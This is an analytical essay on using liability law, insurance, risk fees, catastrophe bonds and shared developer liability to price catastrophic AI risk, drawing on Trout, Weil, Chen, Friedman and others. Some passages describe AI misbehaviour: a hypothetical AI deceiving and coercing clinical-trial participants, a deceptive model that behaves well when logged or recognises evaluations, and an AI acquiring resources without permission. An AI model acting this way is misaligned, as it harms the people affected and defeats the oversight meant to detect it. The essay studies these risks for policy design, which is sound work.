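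Their most serious criticism is that insurers can make things worse. A liability insurer loses money when a court orders payment, and it can avoid this by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. After a company suffers a cyberattack, its insurer often brings in lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. This reduces the company's liability, but it also stops the company and others from learning what went wrong. An AI insurer that did the same would hide the evidence that audits and lawsuits depend on.

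Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections even if they cannot price each company's risk. Cyber insurers already refuse companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. He adds that a premium based on size still discourages companies from deploying too much too soon, and that cyber insurance has been profitable in most years. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims.

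These replies answer only part of the objection. Profits show that premiums cover claims in total, as Trout accepts, but an insurer can achieve that without distinguishing safer customers from riskier ones. Requiring known protections helps against known failures, but much of the danger from a frontier model may come from failures nobody has seen. The sceptics seem right about insurance as companies usually buy it. Trout tries to avoid the problems in their examples by proposing one specialised insurer, a few large customers and strict liability, a combination nobody has yet tried for AI.

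### Contracts that pay on logged behaviour

An AI agent that edits files, issues refunds or changes a database can log every action, leaving records that a factory or a driver does not. An insurer can use the log to set premiums or stop a risky action before it happens.

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers should price each task rather than each model, because the same model may be harmless in a test environment but cause ruinous losses in a bank. Their method scores each logged action on features such as how hard it is to reverse and how much it could affect, then combines the score with the customer's assets and the policy's terms. For instance, a task with a 2 per cent chance of a 300,000-dollar loss, under a policy with a deductible of 50,000 dollars and a limit of 200,000, has an expected claim of 4,000 dollars. If having a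 human review the action would prevent the loss and costs less than 4,000 dollars, the insurer should require the review.

In a simulated portfolio, this method reduced the average pricing error from 17,700 to 569 dollars per task. The comparison is biased in the method's favour, because the losses came from rules the researchers wrote rather than from real claims. On 5,000 real logs of coding agents, the risk score ranked the riskier of two runs higher only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using the logs to decide when to intervene cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, but the researchers had to assign these losses too. No insurer yet has a history of settled claims for AI agents to check such figures against.

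Xu and colleagues also conclude that an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not insurable. An insurer can learn from past logs only if the agent has a defined role with limited permissions, so that its tasks are similar. These restrictions exclude much of what makes frontier systems worrying.

Logged contracts also give the insured company new ways to cheat. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies a contract that charges the company for each risky action, and lists five:

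- It can split a large action into small ones that escape the charge.
- It can wait to see the charge before choosing which action counts as the safe alternative.
- It can route actions through several accounts or related companies.
- It can use a model whose commands are so badly formed that they fail before the insurer's software evaluates them.
- It can declare a reliable model and run a cheaper one.

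In Chen's example, an agent issues refunds and the insurer charges half of any amount above 100 dollars per account. Refunds of 1,000 dollars through one account cost 450 dollars, but the same refunds split evenly over ten accounts cost nothing. The remedy is to charge on the total across all accounts under common control.

If the contract treats an invalid command as a safe outcome, a company may prefer an unreliable model when the charge it avoids exceeds the value of the completed task plus the cost of the failure. In Chen's tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid commands about 36 per cent of the time. The average charge for a valid action was about 7,100 dollars, so if a completed task was worth 1,350 dollars and a failure cost 500, the insurer would need a fee of roughly 5,300 dollars per invalid command to remove the incentive.

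The penalty for declaring the wrong model must be at least the gain from the lie divided by the chance of detecting it, as with the fine in a random audit. If a profitable lie cannot be detected, no finite penalty deters it.

These remedies deal with a dishonest company but not with a deceptive model. Chen says that a contract nobody can game may still cover an unsafe agent. A dangerous model that behaves well on ordinary tasks would leave the same record as a safe one and earn its developer the same low premium. The insurer also needs assurance that the log is complete, but the developer usually controls the computers that keep it.

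### The market in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. When Trout surveyed the market in 2025, brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the harm seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots or breaches of copyright. The policies offered less cover for catastrophes, because they almost always excluded war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limited the payment for any single claim.

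Insurers have since begun to separate AI from other risks. Bauer, who relies on trade reports, writes that general liability policies began to carry exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026, and that insurers started to sell policies specifically for AI liability over the same period. These AI policies have total limits in the tens of millions of dollars for each organisation.

Such limits may suit a company that uses a chatbot, but are small for a frontier developer. A $50 million policy would cover a tenth of the harm in the running example, and its limit would be a fortieth of the minimum Trout proposes. If Bauer's model is right, larger limits would not help reveal dangerous systems unless insurers also inspected the systems.

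It is much less clear how closely underwriters examine the models they cover. Bauer writes that no insurer yet sells professional liability cover in which the depth of inspection is disclosed and priced separately. He adds that no current policy form includes a question about whether the insurer's audit relies on the same AI models as the audited firm, in which case both could miss the same errors. Trout mentions protection against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system) only as something insurers might one day require. If underwriters still price mainly by size and sector, the new exclusions deprive some victims of compensation but remove little information about which systems are safe.

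## Losses too large to be paid for afterwards

AI liability policies with limits in the tens of millions of dollars would cover very little of the damage from a real catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No developer or insurer could pay for a loss on the scale of the pandemic. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil puts the largest existing insurance policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

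Weil calls harms beyond this point "practically non-compensable". Some would cost more than anyone could pay. Others would stop the courts from working, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

Suppose a dangerous system (D) has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and a safe one (S) has almost no chance of causing one. The expected harm is $10 billion in D and close to zero in S, so the developer's expected payment should be about $10 billion higher in D. But the swing bound derived earlier limits this difference to the amount the court can collect after the event, multiplied by the gap between the two probabilities.

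| What the court can collect after the catastrophe | Largest difference in expected payment between D and S |
|---|---|
| **$10 trillion** | $10 billion |
| **$500 billion** | $500 million |
| **$10 billion** | $10 million |
| **Nothing** | 0 |

In the last row, a promise to pay after the catastrophe costs the developer nothing in either state. An auditor would not value a claim to money after the catastrophe either, so test contracts that depend on such a claim also fail.

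The developer's staff would also die in the worst case, so they have some reason to be careful. But no court order changes that loss, and it is a tiny part of the total harm. Weil gives the example of a project with an even chance of earning $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The company may find this attractive, although it is a bad bet for everyone else.

When a loss would be too large to pay for afterwards, a payment can depend on the AI safety state only if someone collects it before the catastrophe or finds more people to pay it.

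### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller harm. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation for the victim's own loss. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. They can sue for ordinary compensation, but the developer could not have been confident that the system would do nothing worse.

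Suppose a dangerous system has a 1 in 50 chance of causing one such near miss before any catastrophe. For the developer's expected payment to be $10 billion, the developer would have to pay 50 times as much, or $500 billion, if the near miss happened.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the damages among victims:

award = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

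N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, here $10 billion. C_P is the harm to this victim, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If those precautions halve the injuries and cut the catastrophic risk by 10 per cent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of E_P over all compensable harms. A patient injured by an arithmetic mistake would receive little, because checking the arithmetic does not do much to prevent a catastrophe.

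If the clinical trial does $100 million of harm, C_T is a fiftieth of that, or $2 million, and the awards add up to $500 billion. This total depends on C_T being an expectation formed in advance. Weil suggests that courts could estimate C_T from the harm a system has actually done, but that would make it $100 million and reduce the awards to $10 billion. Since near misses are rare, the developer would then expect to pay only $200 million.

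Setting N again requires information about the hidden state, because the court has to decide how large a risk a reasonable developer would have seen when it trained or released the system. Weil suggests evaluating whether the model is capable of following specific routes to catastrophe, and then how likely it would be to follow each one. But a model may recognise these tests, and any error in the estimate changes the damages proportionally. If one expert puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the first will recommend damages of $50 billion and the second $5 trillion.

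In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs some estimate of the risk's size. He adds in the interview that a regulator who writes safety rules must also know what developers should do about the risk. He argues that juries can make large errors as long as the errors are not biased in one direction.

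That last reply works only if the developer can pay the full award. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $250 billion or $750 billion. The average award of $500 billion is right, but a developer with assets of $500 billion would pay only $375 billion on average, because it couldn't pay all of the larger award.

Limited assets also change which precautions are worth taking. The table shows, in billions of dollars, the punitive damages that a developer with a dangerous system can expect to pay if the court estimates every risk correctly.

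| Developer's assets | No precautions | Near misses halved | Catastrophic risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 trillion** | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **$500 billion** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **$100 billion** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With assets of $1 trillion, the developer gains nothing by halving the frequency of near misses, because the damages for each one double. With $500 billion, it cannot pay the doubled damages, so making near misses rarer saves it as much as reducing the risk of catastrophe. With $100 billion, it saves money only by making near misses rarer. Even the richest developer would escape punitive damages if it could eliminate near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

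Weil recognises this danger. Replying to comments on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says courts should give heavy weight to the elasticities, so that damages attach mainly to injuries whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. This would help against harmless fixes for minor faults, but would do little about a developer that trains its model to avoid only the offences people notice. He also argues that the scheme can work without a near miss, because developers will take care if they expect to pay for one. But he concedes that it would give too little incentive to prevent catastrophes that seldom have smaller precursors, and that those would need other policies.

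Weil would address developers' limited assets by requiring them to buy insurance that scales with their models' dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have to accept the risk before training or release, which might restrain a developer that underestimates that risk. But a $10 billion policy would cover only 2% of the damages in the example.

American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. He was still advocating it in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised his talk on the subject.

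### Risk fees and the state as insurer

If a court must estimate the catastrophic risk anyway, the state could estimate it earlier and charge the developer immediately. In the example, the developer would pay a $10 billion fee instead of facing a 1 in 50 chance of owing $500 billion, and far more developers could afford the fee.

Weil objects to such a tax because nobody can judge in advance how risky a particular system is. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government insurance programme that would rely on risk estimates from experts, including the developers. Developers that train models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters. The experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey, and a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum would reward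 them for honest answers.

Trout prefers this fee to punitive damages partly because it makes clearer to developers which risks to reduce. He suspects that a company facing punitive damages might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The survey also lets developers report what their private information implies about the risk without revealing that information.

The fee can follow the safety state only as closely as the experts' estimates do. If one system in ten is dangerous and the experts cannot tell which, they will put the average risk at 1 in 10,000 and every developer will pay $1 billion. Trout's sample question makes this rather likely because it is about the danger from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. Two developers with equally large models would pay the same fee, even if one had been much more careful. The survey could cover each developer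 separately, but few outsiders would know enough to answer.

Developers know more, but they want low fees. Suppose the state averages 100 answers, and a developer that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 reports zero. This lowers the average by 1 in 100,000 and the fee by $100 million, so the reward for honesty must be worth more than that. Trout suggests raising the reward, or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. The answer would then affect only its competitors' fees, so the developer would have a reason to break any agreement to understate the risk, but also a reason to overstate it.

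Trout proposes filling most of the survey with independent experts, fining collusion heavily and rewarding whistleblowers. These measures make honesty more likely, but the truth serum still has uninformative equilibria, and independent experts have the least access. Trout calls for more tests of the method.

The fees would pay for safety research under a formula that favours projects with many contributors. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the standard version of the formula would bring its total to $16 million, whereas a single gift of $4 million would attract no public money. The formula helps with research whose benefits spread to competitors, but the state must check that the contributors are independent.

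The state also has reason to charge in advance because it already bears much of the risk. It cannot credibly promise to leave victims without help or let an important industry collapse. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". He concedes, however, that governments are judgment-proof too when the loss is extinction. The fee is then a tax on risk, which may still encourage care although nobody will receive a payout.

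### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power has relied on a government backstop since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, these provide about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

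The system has handled past accidents well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* recounts that insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has exhausted the first layer. But the Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The liability limit for a similar accident at an American site with three reactors would be $47.8 billion, so critics regard the limit as a subsidy.

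Most of these payments depend little on how safe a particular reactor is. After an accident, a well-run plant would owe as much as a badly run one. The government also used to charge each plant an indemnity fee proportional to its power output. Trout points out that the only thing this fee could encourage operators to do was build smaller plants. A fee based mainly on computing power has the same weakness, because it would encourage developers to train smaller models rather than safer ones.

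In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout nevertheless recommends much of the nuclear regime for AI. The developer alone would be liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, regardless of fault but only up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout answers the objection that a cap weakens the incentive for care by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. A legal cap well above the developer's assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would let victims collect more. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful rather than just less active. But a regulator may want less activity from a developer with a dangerous system.

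To apply this rule, a court would also have to decide which events "easily could have" become catastrophes, which again requires estimating the hidden risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over what counts as an insurable AI incident. The Paris Convention, which combines private, national and international cover for nuclear accidents, is easier to apply because instruments can detect a release of radiation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also favours the nuclear model, acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident.

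### Catastrophe bonds

If the money for a payment is set aside in advance, the payment won't fail for lack of money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors buy the bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a specified disaster occurs, the entity uses some or all of the money to cover the losses. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

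The coupon has to cover the expected loss and compensate investors for an unfamiliar risk. AI Frontiers assumes that investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and want four to six times that on top, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover 0.05 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

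Setting money aside secures the payout but does not make the developer's own payment depend on the state. Investors who cannot tell S from D would charge every developer the same coupon and bear the loss themselves after a disaster. The bond alone therefore gives the developer no more reason to be careful than full insurance at a fixed premium.

AI Frontiers would therefore add a surcharge based on an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index", which would combine audits with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The index would serve the same purpose as an insurer's inspection, but the developer of a dangerous model that passed the evaluations would pay a low coupon. AI Frontiers argues that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research are already building suitable evaluations, and that the first bonds could be small while the methods improve.

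The event that releases the money must also be provable. A court judgment against the developer is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a specified amount of resources without permission, allows faster payment, but the bond's designers must foresee which events will matter. Paying when AI-related losses across the industry exceed a threshold avoids disputes over which developer caused the harm, but makes each developer's own conduct matter less. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which a measurable failure moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who was responsible.

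Investors might refuse to buy the bonds at plausible prices because the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed, which is how AI Frontiers would interpret a refusal, or because an AI disaster would also hurt their technology shares. The price carries no information about the risk of extinction, because investors would lose everything in that event with or without the bond. Even someone who thinks extinction is likely therefore has no reason to demand a higher coupon. AI Frontiers still expects the bonds to make extinction less likely, because the safety practices that lower the coupon should also help prevent the worst outcomes. This relies on the same link between smaller and larger disasters as Weil's punitive damages.

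### Shared liability among developers

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the developer responsible for the loss cannot. He models this on the American funds through which insurers cover the claims of an insolvent competitor. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which the state might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

If five developers with assets of $500 billion each shared liability, a court could collect $2.5 trillion after the catastrophe instead of $500 billion. This would help victims but still cover only a quarter of the loss. Weil notes that, in general, sharing liability raises the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten, and has no effect if no court survives.

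The developer with the dangerous system still expects to pay only $0.5 billion, because it can't lose more than its own assets. Its four rivals now expect to pay $2 billion in total. Friedman's main argument is that this gives them a reason to watch the developer. If a $1.5 billion repair would remove the danger, the developer would not pay for it alone, but all five would gain if the rivals contributed $1.2 billion.

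The rivals would offer $1.2 billion for the repair only if they knew enough about the danger. If they put the chance of danger at 10 per cent, the repair would save them only $0.2 billion on average. Friedman replies that developers have more expertise and better resources than regulators and can act faster. That is true of AI in general, but a rival normally cannot see another company's internal tests or unreleased models. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements with independent audits, which would give them some of this access. They could not get the same information from the formula for dividing the liability, because it measures size more than safety.

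A regulator may not be able to trust even informed rivals. Suppose rivals could ask the regulator to halt the developer's system, and a halt would bring one rival $1 billion of extra business. That rival would gain $1 billion from a halt in S and $1.5 billion in D, because in D a halt would also remove its expected liability of $0.5 billion. It would therefore request a halt in both states. Charging $1.2 billion for each request would restore the preference reversal, since a request would leave the rival $0.2 billion worse off in S and $0.3 billion better off in D. To set that charge, the regulator would need a fairly good estimate of how much business the rival would gain.

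The opposite danger is that the developers agree to leave one another alone. Friedman suggests exempting them from competition law so that they can cooperate on safety, but they could use the same meetings to agree to keep standards low. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* relies on the developers' shared financial exposure to prevent this. But even if the five acted in their common interest, they would behave like a single company with assets of $2.5 trillion. They would refuse to spend $3 billion to prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, because they would bear only $2.5 billion of it.

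Friedman also considers whether a developer might take less care because others will pay. His simplest answer is that the others should pay only after the developer has exhausted its own assets, so that it has as much to lose as before. He would allow exceptions, since bankrupting a developer might interrupt valuable safety work or transfer its technology to someone less careful. In those cases, the others could lend the developer the money. He argues that any remaining carelessness gives the others a stronger reason to intervene.

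Nuclear power offers some evidence that companies can police one another. The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares good practice. In one case Trout describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. He attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulation. But many of these utilities served separate regions and had little to gain from a neighbour's trouble, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods.
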